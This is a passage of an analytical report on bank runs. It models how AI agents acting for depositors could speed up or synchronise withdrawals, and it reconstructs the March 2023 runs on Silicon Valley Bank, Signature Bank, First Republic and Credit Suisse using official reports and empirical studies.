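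where $g$ and $l$ are again what a depositor who stays gains if the bank survives and loses if it fails. Suppose $l/(g+l)$ is 80% and people succeed half the time. The cutoff is 40% with no agents, 60% if half the depositors use them and 80% if all do. A bank that can pay out half of its deposits is safe in the first case but suffers a run in the other two. The agents make staying less attractive even for people who have no agent, because more of the money that tries to leave will get out.

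More accurate private information leaves the cutoff where it was, so runs are no more likely, but it makes withdrawals closer to all or nothing. Fewer depositors mistakenly leave a bank just above the cutoff, while nearly all leave a bank just below it.

Similar information is more troublesome because it can make both a run and calm possible equilibria again. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes investors' information more similar, because firms buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and LSEG, and adopt model designs that have worked for others. They call the result a risk monoculture. When investors disagree, some buy while others sell, which absorbs part of a shock, but investors with the same view all trade in the same direction.

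Correlated errors can cause a run even if agents rarely make mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of misreading a harmless report and withdrawing its owner's money. On average, ten will withdraw, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the number will almost never be much above 20, which is too few to cause a run. If the agents all use the same model and make the same error, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 withdraw together, which could cause one.

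Most cases would lie somewhere in between. If each agent withdraws by mistake with probability $q$, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is $\rho$, the share of $n$ agents that withdraws has variance

$$q(1-q)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With 1,000 agents and $q$ at 1%, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the share typically differs from its average, is 0.3 percentage points if the errors are independent and 4.5 points if their correlation is 0.2. Having a million agents would barely reduce the 4.5 points, because adding agents averages out only the uncorrelated part of their errors.

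Danielsson and Uthemann also expect that crises which once took days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours. They argue that institutions could fail in conditions that used to be safe because they would have less time to adjust. This is plausible, but it does not follow from their equations, in which everyone chooses once and no time passes. Predicting how many minutes a crisis would last requires an assumption about how fast the money leaves.

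### How long the cash lasts

Suppose half of the remaining deposits leave every $h$ hours. After $t$ hours, the share still in the bank is $2^{-t/h}$. If the bank has ready cash equal to a share $b$ of its original deposits, the cash lasts for

$$t=h\log_2\frac{1}{1-b}.$$

With a 20% buffer, this is $0.32h$, so the cash lasts 7.7 hours if $h$ is one day and about three minutes if $h$ is ten minutes. The table shows what would happen if officials needed six hours to respond.

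| Half of the remaining deposits leave every | The 20% buffer lasts | Share of deposits demanded within six hours | Buffer left after six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 7.7 hours | 16% | 4% of deposits |
| 4 hours | 1.3 hours | 65% | None |
| 1 hour | 19 minutes | 98% | None |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | Almost 100% | None |

In the slowest run, officials finish 1.7 hours before the cash runs out. They would be too late if deposits halved in less than 18.6 hours. In the fastest run, they finish almost six hours after the cash has gone. To be in time, they would have had to finish within 3 minutes and 13 seconds.

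The third column also gives the buffer a bank would need to last six hours. A bank that lost half of its remaining deposits every hour would need cash for 98% of its original deposits, so it could hardly lend at all.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- **Who can leave.** The formula treats all deposits as able to run. If insured customers hold half of the deposits and stay, the same cash covers 40% of the money that might leave. It then lasts 17.7 hours in the slowest run and 7.4 minutes in the fastest.
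- **When the clock starts.** Officials notice the run as soon as it begins. A slow start would give them longer, but only if they recognised it, and the weak bank with ten quiet rounds shows how they might not.
- **How the money moves.** Payment systems stay open and carry every transfer, and the proportion leaving per hour never changes.
- **What the bank does.** It neither borrows nor sells anything. Doing either could keep it going after the cash runs out, although few banks could find a buyer for their loans in three minutes.

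The ten-minute figure is an assumption about depositors as a group. Very fast agents that act at different times could still produce the one-day case, while ordinary customers who all react to the same alert could come much closer to the ten-minute case.

### Whether speed also helps a bank recover

Speed could also work in the bank's favour. An agent that withdraws money within minutes of a warning could read a government guarantee and return the money just as fast. That would be an improvement on past runs, which Correia and colleagues found had lasting effects even on banks that survived them, although they had little effect on the long-term viability of sound banks. Danielsson and Uthemann likewise expect AI to absorb small shocks but amplify large ones.

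He and Xiong's model supports part of this argument, since lenders who can leave quickly have less to fear from staying. But this reassurance outweighs the fear that other lenders will leave only if the firm has very reliable credit lines, so easy exit should calm lenders most at a bank that already has strong support. In the model's main example, the credit lines would have to keep the firm going for about a year, on average, if every lender refused to renew when their loan came due.

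A guarantee also does more to stop withdrawals than to reverse them. It removes the reason to withdraw, but someone who has already moved money to another safe bank needs a reason to move it back, such as a better interest rate. An AI agent told to withdraw at the first sign of trouble may have no instructions for moving the money back.

A guarantee from officials can stop a run because depositors can then safely leave their money in the bank, whatever the others do. In the fast-learning example, announcing that the bank was strong would have changed nothing, because everyone already knew it.

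Losses from hurried sales remain even if all the money comes back. Suppose the invented bank has $10 million in cash, $90 million in good loans and $92 million in deposits. Depositors withdraw $2 million a minute, the bank can sell loans at once for 80 cents on the dollar, and a guarantee brings every depositor straight back.

If the guarantee comes after four minutes, the bank has paid out only cash and recovers completely. If it comes after 15 minutes, the bank has paid out $30 million and sold $25 million of loans for $20 million. When the depositors return, the bank has $95 million of assets against $92 million of deposits, so it survives with $3 million of its original $8 million of equity.

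The point of no return is again 21 minutes. After that, the bank remains insolvent unless someone puts in new capital, however quickly the agents bring the money back. If a central bank had lent against the loans instead, the bank could have repaid the central bank with the returning deposits and kept its equity, less the interest.

A very fast run might do less damage of this kind. A bank that loses its cash in three minutes will probably stop paying before it can sell anything, which leaves its loans intact. A guarantee could then still restore the bank if officials can reopen it before the closure itself destroys much of the loans' value.

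## The runs of March 2023 hour by hour

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for venture capital firms and the start-ups they financed, and had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje, 2025) reports that by the end of the year the bonds SVB planned to keep until they matured were worth $15.1 billion less than its books showed. Its equity was about $16 billion, and almost 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

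The Federal Reserve's April review (2023) stops at 8 March, the day SVB's trouble became public. Most of what is known about later events comes from state regulators' testimony, congressional auditors and news reports. Times are US Eastern, three hours ahead of California, where SVB was based.

### Wednesday evening to Thursday afternoon

On the evening of Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold nearly all the bonds it had not committed to keep, at a loss of $1.8 billion, and that it wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The rating agency Moody's downgraded SVB's parent company the same evening. California's bank regulator learned of the sale from the press release, because SVB was not required to notify it beforehand.

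SVB's shares fell 60% on Thursday. *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* (2023) puts that day's withdrawal requests at about $42 billion in roughly eight hours, a quarter of the bank's $166 billion of deposits. That is $5.25 billion an hour, or nearly $90 million a minute. In the 2008 crisis, bank regulators treated a loss of about 2% of deposits in a day as a stress scenario. SVB paid out about $36 billion, and another $6 billion of requests were still queued when it closed for good. The bank ended Thursday overdrawn by $958 million.

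Hewlett, who headed the California regulator, says the bank told the regulator's staff about the run as withdrawals accelerated during the day. According to Scott and Kortje, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the Treasury in Washington did not learn of the run until 3 p.m., nearly a day after SVB's announcement. The chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, did not learn of it until the evening. It is unclear when the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, SVB's main federal supervisor, found out.

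At 3 p.m., four hours remained before the nightly closing of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for moving money and securities between banks.

### Three attempts to find $20 billion

SVB had two emergency lenders. The Federal Reserve, which lends through its discount window, can create the money it lends. The Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, one of 11 regional lenders owned by their member banks, has to raise money by selling debt. SVB had prepared mainly to borrow from the Home Loan Bank, where it had $25.9 billion of spare collateral at the end of 2022, compared with $5.3 billion at the Federal Reserve.

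On Thursday afternoon, SVB asked the Home Loan Bank for $20 billion. According to GAO's *Federal Home Loan Banks*, a 2024 report by Congress's audit office, Home Loan Banks typically fill requests from established members within minutes. But this request was very large and came late in the day, and the Home Loan Bank wanted to understand why SVB's depositors were leaving. It had already lent SVB $30 billion, up from $20 billion at the start of the month. It did not make the new loan and began reducing its exposure to SVB the same day.

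SVB then asked the Home Loan Bank to transfer $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve. According to Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*, the Home Loan Bank first had to work out how much collateral to keep against its existing loans. It could not complete the steps that day.

The third attempt went through BNY Mellon, which held some of SVB's securities in custody. After BNY Mellon's daily cut-off, SVB sent an instruction to move $20 billion of them. BNY Mellon agreed to make an exception, but the Federal Reserve required a test transfer first, and there was no time for one before Fedwire closed at 7 p.m. The Federal Reserve declined to keep Fedwire open. Scott and Kortje could not establish why, but suggest that the Board may have heard of the run too late to arrange an extension.

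The Federal Reserve's *Additional Information on Other Credit Extensions* confirms that SVB had discount window loans before it failed, and GAO reports that the bank could borrow up to the lending value of the collateral it already had in place.

The $20 billion of securities from BNY Mellon reached the Federal Reserve on Friday morning. By then, SVB expected depositors to ask for another $100 billion that day. Together with Thursday's requests, that would have been about 86% of its deposits.

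A $20 billion loan on Thursday would have covered less than four hours of withdrawals at that day's average pace. If Friday's requests had arrived evenly over eight hours, it would have covered 96 minutes of them. The loan could have done more only if it had persuaded depositors to stay. Scott and Kortje think a public promise on Thursday to lend SVB whatever it needed might have prevented Friday's requests. That is possible, but a promise to lend against good collateral is weaker than a guarantee of deposits, and SVB's depositors could see from its accounts that losses on its bonds had been nearly as large as its equity.

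### Whether SVB had enough to pledge

Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told senators that SVB lacked the cash or collateral to keep up with the withdrawals. Scott and Kortje doubt this. They estimate that SVB needed about $101 billion to meet Friday's withdrawal requests and clear its overdraft. Its remaining bonds had a market value of $76.2 billion. The Federal Reserve would have deducted up to 8% as a safety margin, or haircut, leaving at least $70.1 billion. Counting SVB's $73.6 billion of loans at only half their book value adds $36.8 billion, for a total of at least $106.9 billion.

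That total does not subtract the $30 billion that SVB owed the Home Loan Bank, which had first claim on part of the same assets. Subtracting it leaves about $77 billion, which is $24 billion short. Valuing the loans at 78% of book value, roughly what a buyer paid for them later that month, would have raised the total to about $98 billion. Counting the bonds at face value and leaving the loans at half of book value would have produced about the same total. The Federal Reserve would have had to do both to comfortably exceed the $101 billion.

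The law allowed this, since it requires only that discount window loans be secured to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. But officials would have had to value the loan book generously with only one night to examine it, and the bank might have been insolvent. Scott and Kortje call SVB solvent because accounting rules let it carry the bonds at cost, but the California regulator declared it both insolvent and short of cash. If the loans are valued at the price the buyer later paid, SVB's combined losses on loans and bonds were about twice its equity, although a buyer of a failed bank can demand a low price.

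### Friday: one bank closes and another runs short

The California regulator worked with federal officials through the night and closed SVB at 11:39 a.m. on Friday 10 March, less than 48 hours after the announcement. It appointed the FDIC as receiver, in charge of the failed bank's assets and debts. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank. Uninsured depositors did not yet know whether or when they would get all their money.

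Scott and Kortje count runs on 21 other American banks after SVB's failure. The worst that Friday was at Signature Bank in New York, which had $110 billion of assets and, like SVB, mostly uninsured deposits. According to *Statement of Adrienne A. Harris* (2023), customers made about 1,600 withdrawal requests within hours, totaling $18.6 billion, or 20% of deposits. The requests left Signature nearly $4 billion short. The Home Loan Bank of New York told GAO that until that evening it had believed Signature had adequate cash.

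Like SVB, Signature had most of its collateral in the wrong place. It had not arranged to pledge its available assets directly to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and it too missed its custodian's cut-off. This time, however, the Home Loan Bank signed an agreement that put the Federal Reserve's claim on some of Signature's securities ahead of its own, so the securities did not have to move. The New York Fed then lent $5.6 billion against them.

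The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open until 11:30 p.m., four and a half hours later than usual. Signature used the extra time to send 692 payments worth about $14 billion. About 1,000 more, worth $4.6 billion, had to wait until Monday.

A day earlier, the Federal Reserve had refused SVB a later closing time. The 7 p.m. limit was therefore partly the Fed's choice, although Signature was also easier to help because its shortfall was about $4 billion. SVB wanted $20 billion on Thursday and would have needed $100 billion on Friday.

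### The weekend decisions

Harris, New York's superintendent of financial services, had to decide with the FDIC whether Signature could open on Monday. On Saturday afternoon, regulators gave the bank until 4 p.m. to send figures on its cash and withdrawals. The first figures arrived at 4:44 p.m. and were incomplete. At 10 p.m., the bank's executives cut their estimate of the securities it could pledge from more than $5 billion to $900 million, without explaining why.

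Withdrawal requests kept growing while the payment system was closed. Signature's estimate of the withdrawals it still had to pay rose from about $2 billion on Saturday night to $4 billion on Sunday morning, and to between $7.4 billion and $7.9 billion by Sunday evening. Regulators thought the bank should also prepare for about $11 billion of new requests on Monday, but they could count on only $4.27 billion of cash.

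Signature had other assets, but could not borrow against them in time. The New York Fed would not accept $18 billion of Signature's loans as collateral because foreign investors were involved, and said assessing the bank's commercial property loans would take weeks. Between noon and 3:09 p.m. on Sunday, the bank sent four different plans for raising cash. The last three carried a warning that regulators should not definitively rely on them. Harris's department closed Signature at about 5:30 p.m.

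Meanwhile, federal officials were deciding what to do about uninsured depositors. The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank at the lowest cost to its insurance fund, which prevents it from using the fund to cover uninsured deposits. The systemic risk exception lifts that rule. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the exception. The Treasury secretary must then decide, after consulting the president, that following the normal rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

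At 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all depositors at SVB and Signature would have access to their money on Monday. That was about 54 hours after SVB closed and 45 minutes after Signature did.

They could not have given SVB this guarantee on Thursday, however quickly they voted. Since 2010, the exception has applied only to banks already in receivership, and a wider increase in deposit guarantees has required a joint resolution of Congress.

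The Federal Reserve also announced the Bank Term Funding Program on Sunday. It offered banks loans of up to one year against government-backed bonds, which it valued at face value rather than market price. Under those terms, SVB's remaining bonds would have counted for about $91 billion instead of $76.2 billion. The program used a special emergency power, so it needed approval from the Treasury, which also provided up to $25 billion to cover losses. The Federal Reserve also dropped its haircuts on government-backed bonds at the discount window, according to Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

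On Monday morning, the FDIC (2023) opened a temporary bank for SVB's customers and gave them full access to their deposits. It did the same for Signature's customers. Other banks borrowed heavily. Discount window loans rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to about $153 billion on 15 March, and the new programme lent $11.9 billion in its first week. These measures came within days of each other, so nobody can say with confidence which calmed depositors most.

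### Two banks with more time

First Republic Bank in San Francisco had $212.6 billion of assets and many wealthy customers. It began losing deposits on the same Friday as Signature but stayed open for another 52 days.

First Republic used the same Home Loan Bank and regional Federal Reserve Bank as SVB. On Friday 10 March, the Home Loan Bank lent it about $8 billion but could not fill a later request for $7 billion, for much the same reasons it had given SVB. First Republic then had a weekend to arrange what SVB had attempted in an afternoon. By Sunday, First Republic and the two lenders had signed an agreement on who had first claim to which loans. Under that agreement, the Home Loan Bank gave up its first claim on as much as $121 billion of collateral over the following weeks, so that First Republic could borrow against it from the Federal Reserve.

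On 16 March, 11 large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic. The bank also borrowed up to $109 billion through the discount window. Even so, its deposits, excluding the $30 billion, fell from $176 billion at the end of 2022 to $74 billion by the end of March. The loans kept it open but did not make it profitable, because they cost more in interest than its assets earned.

The extra weeks gave the FDIC time to find a buyer. It collected bids over the last weekend of April, and on Monday 1 May the California regulator closed First Republic and JPMorgan Chase took over all its deposits. No depositor lost money, and officials did not need the systemic risk exception. However, the FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* records an estimated loss of $15.6 billion.

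Official capital measures gave little warning at either bank. Reviews for the FDIC's inspector general found that Signature (FDIC OIG, 2023) and First Republic (FDIC OIG, 2023) were both classed as well capitalised before they failed.

Credit Suisse had even longer. Its customers withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022, after years of losses and scandals and a wave of rumours that October. On 15 March 2023, its largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and the share price fell by as much as 30%. That evening, the Swiss National Bank and the financial regulator FINMA said publicly that the central bank would lend to Credit Suisse if necessary. Within hours, Credit Suisse announced that it would borrow up to 50 billion francs.

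The loan gave Credit Suisse only a few more days. On Sunday 19 March, the Swiss government announced that UBS would take over the bank. The government used emergency powers to let the central bank lend more, with a federal guarantee, and to let the merger go ahead without a shareholder vote. Swiss officials had months to prepare for a crisis but still needed new legal powers.

### What the weekends made possible

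Officials got most of the time they used from the weekend. Signature's customers could request withdrawals on Saturday and Sunday, but the bank could not send the money through Fedwire. While regulators argued about the bank's figures, the requests therefore grew to nearly $8 billion without draining its remaining cash. First Republic's lenders had the same two days to reach their agreement, and Swiss officials used a weekend to settle the sale of Credit Suisse.

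If SVB had made its announcement on Thursday evening instead of Wednesday, depositors would probably have withdrawn the $42 billion on Friday, and officials would have had the weekend to prepare for the next $100 billion in withdrawals. They might still have closed the bank, as they did Signature, but they could have valued its assets and looked for a buyer first.

The weekend also held up some of the rescue work. The Home Loan Banks do not lend at weekends, and the Federal Reserve's system for transferring securities was closed. Signature's lenders had to start drafting a second agreement to get round these limits, but regulators closed the bank before the lenders had finished. Keeping payment systems open all the time would remove such obstacles, but it would also let depositors withdraw money all weekend.

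### Where the official response lost time

SVB's collateral transfers failed on its last day as staff at the banks, the Home Loan Banks and the Federal Reserve tried to work around fixed closing times, a required test and contracts that nobody had signed in advance. Removing those delays would have got SVB its $20 billion on Thursday, but it would not have helped officials value the bank's loans or given them the power to guarantee its deposits.

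Some steps overlapped, so the times in the table do not add up to a total. The times of the votes on the systemic risk exception are not public, and the figure for that step is an upper limit.

| Step | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature Bank | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nearly a day from the announcement until the Federal Reserve's board knew of the run | Same day, though one lender saw no shortage of cash until evening | **People:** staff had to notice the run and pass on the news |
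| Valuation | Still in dispute when the bank closed | About a day of changing figures; weeks for property loans | **People:** officials had to judge the assets, often from poor records |
| Legal votes | Up to 54 hours after closure | Up to 45 minutes after closure, since officials were already preparing the measure for SVB | **Law, then people:** the bank had to fail before two boards and the Treasury secretary could act |
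| Collateral transfer | Thursday afternoon to Friday morning, too late to help | Friday evening, through an agreement between lenders | **Payment and legal systems:** cut-off times, a test transfer and missing contracts |
| Announcement | 6:15 p.m. on Sunday | 6:15 p.m. on Sunday | **The earlier steps:** publishing the decision took little time once officials had made it |

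## Why the 2023 runs were so fast

Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) asked for a quarter of their money in one day. In the 1984 run on Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, creditors took ten days to withdraw 30% of the bank's funding. Explanations for the difference include bond losses, online banking, Twitter and SVB's unusual customers, and they have different implications for AI agents. If easier transfers made the 2023 runs fast, agents that move money by themselves should make runs even faster. If the main reason was that large customers all reacted to the same warning, whether agents will act at the same time matters more than how easily they can move money.

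### Who moved the money

Anyone who leaves a bank electronically has to send the money somewhere else, so a run leaves a trace in payment records. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records from Fedwire, which carries mostly large transfers. They studied 663 banks that sent at least 30 Fedwire payments on an average day, and gave each bank a daily score:

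$$z=\frac{n-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $n$ is the money the bank received that day minus the money it sent, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of $n$ over the year to February 2023. If a bank receives an average of $10 million more than it sends each day, with a standard deviation of $50 million, then a day when it sends $240 million more than it receives has a score of −5.

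Cipriani and colleagues counted a bank as having a run if its score fell below −5 on any business day from 9 to 14 March. Fewer than 0.2% of scores in the previous year were that low, and they excluded any bank that had a score that low during that year. They also ignored payments to and from the Home Loan Banks, because an emergency loan would have counted as incoming money and hidden the run.

The test identified 22 banks. Liberty Street Economics' *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), a summary by the same economists, dates five runs to Friday 10 March and 19 to Monday 13 March, with two banks hit on both days. The value of the payments these banks sent more than tripled, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%. For a bank that usually sends 100 payments of $1 million each, that is like adding 20 payments averaging more than $10 million. At Signature Bank, the average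 withdrawal request was $11.6 million.

Households seem to have played almost no part. They usually move money between banks through the Automated Clearing House, a separate system for smaller payments, and Cipriani and colleagues found nothing unusual there on the days of the runs. But their records cover only about 60% of that system's payments, and they cannot rule out that a slower household run would have followed without the government's guarantee on Sunday.

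On Friday, the banks facing runs sent more than six times as much money as usual to banks with over $250 billion of assets. Their payments to banks with under $100 billion rose by only 90%. A depositor needs an account at the receiving bank before wiring money there, so many of the depositors who ran on Friday were probably institutions that already had accounts at the largest banks. News of SVB's closure came out just before noon, and about 90% of the money that the banks facing runs sent that day left after noon, compared with a little over 60% on other days.

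Monday's outflows were spread through the day, so they were not all orders that customers had placed over the weekend, before the guarantee. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that some depositors may run even if they expect full insurance. But the guarantee covered only SVB and Signature, so customers of other banks could not be sure of the same treatment.

Most of the 22 banks survived by borrowing. Weekly accounts, available for about half of the banks in the study, show that the median run bank lost deposits worth 4.0% of its assets and increased its borrowing by 4.5%. Three-quarters of the run banks had more cash after the run than before it, and they sold hardly any securities. Nearly all borrowed from the Home Loan Banks. Only some used the Federal Reserve's discount window, but a few of those borrowed the equivalent of more than a third of their assets there.

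By the end of June, the average survivor had made up its lost deposits, but it paid about 0.4 percentage points more interest than other banks. In a 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that insured deposits replaced the uninsured ones that had left. Borrowing clearly works against an outflow of 4% of assets, but its success there is much weaker evidence that a bank could survive a day like SVB's by borrowing.

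### Losses made banks weak but did not set the pace

Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks held. Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru argue that such losses can cause a run when a bank also has many uninsured deposits.

Suppose a bank has $90 million of deposits and holds bonds that will repay $100 million at maturity but would sell for only $88 million today. To meet withdrawals, it has to sell bonds at a loss. Ignoring interest, if withdrawals exceed about $73 million, the remaining bonds will not repay the remaining depositors. This amount is the bank's run threshold. A run by uninsured depositors can therefore destroy the bank only if they hold more than 81% of deposits. If the bonds had lost 6% of their value instead of 12%, the bank could repay all its depositors even if they all withdrew at once.

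SVB's depositors were more unusual than its losses. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Cipriani and colleagues, estimated that SVB was among the 1% of banks most reliant on uninsured deposits but only among the 10% with the largest losses. Cookson, Fox and colleagues used a similar method in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023) and estimated SVB's loss at about 12% of the value of its assets, close to the median for their sample. On either estimate, hundreds of banks had losses at least as large.

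The payments study found a similar pattern at the other banks. Before the runs, the 22 banks had less cash than the rest (3.7% of assets against 6.6%), less capital (8.9% against 10.0%) and more uninsured deposits (49% of the total against 39%). Their average loss on bonds they planned to hold to maturity was also larger, but the gap could be due to chance. Publicly traded banks had a 7.6% chance of a run, compared with 1.0% for other banks. Cipriani and colleagues think share prices may have given depositors a common signal.

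A model combining all these traits rated a bank that suffered a run as riskier than a bank without one 83% of the time. Yet 185 of the 602 banks without a run were in the worst tenth for cash, capital, uninsured deposits or bond losses. Weak finances help explain which banks were vulnerable, but not why so many depositors left within the same few hours, because the losses had built up over a year.

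### Whether technology was the main cause

Jonathan Rose's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023) compares the 2023 runs with the worst ones of 1984 and 2008. The last column of the table shows each outflow divided by the number of business days it took.

| Bank | Year | Insured share of deposits | Outflow | Business days | Average outflow per business day |
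|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Signature Bank | 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| First Republic | 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5–10 | 6–11% |

SVB lost deposits about six times as fast as Continental and 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual. These comparisons use average rates, which understate the worst days of the longer runs. First Republic, for example, lost 23% of its deposits on the second business day of its run.

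Technology was probably not the main cause, because runs have not consistently become faster as banking technology improved. Washington Mutual's customers had online banking, but they withdrew money at about a fifth of the pace of Continental's creditors 24 years earlier. Deposit insurance is a likely reason, since it covered most of Washington Mutual's deposits and few of Continental's.

Big companies could already move money electronically in 1984. Continental sold them software for ordering transfers from their own terminals, and banks had been able since the 1970s to wire money through the Federal Reserve in a few minutes. Irvine Sprague, an FDIC official, recalled that Continental's lobby stayed calm while withdrawal orders poured into its wire room.

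Rose estimates that later technology has made withdrawals faster by a few hours, or by a day or two, mainly for households and small businesses. Even a two-day difference would leave much of SVB's speed unexplained. If Thursday's requests had arrived over three days, SVB would have lost about 8% of its deposits a day, still nearly twice Continental's average. But technology would then have tripled the speed of SVB's run, which is a substantial effect.

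That is probably too much credit, because it assumes that every depositor would once have needed two extra days. At Signature, a typical request was for millions of dollars, and customers of that kind could already wire money quickly in 1984. SVB's case is less clear, because many of its customers were start-ups, and a start-up in 1984 would probably not have had its own terminal link to the bank.

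Cipriani and colleagues also cite a study by Benmelech, Yang and Zator, which found that banks with fewer branches and higher spending on information technology lost more deposits in early 2023. This fits the technology explanation, but such banks may attract customers who are more willing to move their money, and quarterly figures cannot show how quickly the deposits left.

Even one extra day could have mattered greatly to officials, since it would have carried much of the run into the weekend.

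### Large depositors with the same advisers

SVB's ten largest depositors held 8% of its deposits, an average of $1.3 billion each, while Continental's ten largest creditors had provided 9% of its funding. These shares are similar, so they do little to explain why SVB's run was so much faster.

The clearer difference is that SVB's customers were more closely connected than Continental's. Continental's corporate creditors came from many industries. SVB's customers often had the same venture capital investors, who reportedly advised them to withdraw, and founders passed the warning on through phone messages and social media. If one investor advises 50 companies to withdraw, that single judgement can cause 50 withdrawals, even if none of the companies follows the bank's accounts.

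Signature had customers who were connected to each other and held very large balances. Its 60 largest depositors held 40% of its deposits, and the top four held about 15%. Cryptocurrency firms, which at one point supplied 30% of deposits, used the bank's network to pay each other instantly. Silvergate, a smaller bank with a similar network, lost 52% of its deposits in late 2022, possibly within a week. Its customers could notice when others stopped trading through the network, and they were used to moving money instantly.

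Rose considers these connections the most unusual feature of the recent runs. The payments data partly support this view. Banks that had runs had fewer uninsured accounts for every billion dollars of deposits (439, compared with 544 at other banks). This concentration still predicted runs after Cipriani and colleagues accounted for the share of deposits that was uninsured. But they had no measure of shared investors or private messages. The evidence for those comes mainly from reports about a few banks, so their effect is hard to quantify.

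Small holders can also leave together. Circle issues USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. On Saturday 11 March, it disclosed that it had $3.3 billion at SVB. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) finds an unusually high number of small USDC transfers into crypto platforms around that time in Austrian data, which suggests that many small holders were trying to get out of USDC. They had no deposit insurance, and the market for their tokens stayed open over the weekend. Households may have stayed calm during the bank runs more because their deposits were insured than because they weren't paying attention.

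### What Twitter added

Patrick McHenry, then chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, called SVB's collapse "the first Twitter fueled bank run". To test Twitter's role at other banks, Cookson and colleagues counted tweets that mentioned each bank's stock ticker between 1 January and 15 February 2023, before people were discussing runs. They split the banks into thirds by this count, with a median of 344 tweets per 30 days in the top third and 22.5 in the bottom third. They then compared the groups' share prices in the first two weeks of March.

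In a June 2023 draft, Cookson and colleagues found that the third of banks most discussed on Twitter lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than the least discussed. In the 2025 revision, they put the extra loss for banks with high Twitter exposure at 4.3 points. The effect was stronger at banks with large losses and many uninsured deposits. Among these banks, those with high Twitter exposure also lost more deposits during the quarter.

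Counting tweets before the run reduces the risk of mistaking a reaction to the crisis for its cause. In an hour-by-hour analysis, Cookson and colleagues also found that heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted further share price falls. In the revised paper, attention made run risks worse, especially when many people retweeted, but negative sentiment did not.

A thread about SVB shows how attention could matter without new information. The account Raging Capital Ventures posted it on 18 January, describing the bank's bond losses and dependence on uninsured deposits. Few people shared the thread at the time, but more than 1,000 did during the run.

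The main weakness is the use of share prices to measure runs. Thirty banks lost more than 20% of their stock market value from 9 to 14 March, but the payments data show runs at only nine of them. Investors can sell a bank's shares because they expect lower profits, even if its depositors stay. The quarterly deposit figures avoid this problem but cannot show whether Twitter shortened a run from several days to one.

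Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, looked for the same pattern between 2009 and 2022. When profits fell, non-core deposits, which include fixed-term deposits above the insurance limit, reacted 74% more strongly at the most discussed third of banks than at the least discussed third. Core deposits, most of which are less likely to be withdrawn, showed no such difference.

Gam and colleagues also studied what happened after Twitter doubled the maximum length of tweets in 2017. Banks that had been discussed little then got about 38% more tweets, and their non-core deposits became more than twice as sensitive to the banks' profits. That increase in sensitivity looks too large for Twitter alone to explain, since the study's main estimates imply that 38% more tweets should raise it by less than a tenth. Twitter probably made existing weaknesses more dangerous, but there is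 little evidence that it determined how fast the run on SVB was.

### What carries over to AI agents

People ordered the withdrawals in 2023 and needed only a day, so the runs are little evidence of how much time automation would save. They are better evidence that a bank can lose a fifth or a quarter of its deposits in a day if large customers receive the same warning and act on it at the same time.

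In 2023, many start-ups acted on the advice of a few investors. AI agents could have a similar effect on companies that have no contact with each other. If many corporate treasurers used the same cash-management agent, its reading of one news report could lead them to withdraw deposits at the same time. This could happen even at a bank like Continental, whose customers came from many industries.

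The number of households that use agents may therefore be a poor measure of the risk of a run. Signature's 60 largest depositors held twice the amount that all its customers tried to withdraw on the Friday. An agent product used by a few dozen corporate clients could be more dangerous to such a bank than one used by a million insured savers.

The signals that agents follow would matter too. If agents had been told in March 2023 to withdraw from any bank whose shares fell by more than 20%, they would have withdrawn from the nine banks that actually suffered runs and from 21 others whose depositors mostly stayed.

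## Which delays AI agents would remove from a run

To leave a bank, a depositor has to notice a sign of trouble, judge it, choose another bank, have an account there, pass security checks and send a payment. The payment then has to settle, meaning the money reaches the other bank. In March 2023, many large customers did all of this within hours, while most households didn't move their money. An AI agent could save the large customers hours at most, but it could lead a household that would never have looked at the bank's financial statements to leave when it would otherwise have stayed.

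The times in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Step | A person | An agent | What the agent cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a signal | Minutes for a corporate treasurer; days or never for a household | Seconds | When the news comes out |
| Judging it | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | Nobody outside the bank knows what its loans would fetch tonight |
| Choosing a destination | Minutes to hours | Seconds | A company's list of approved banks |
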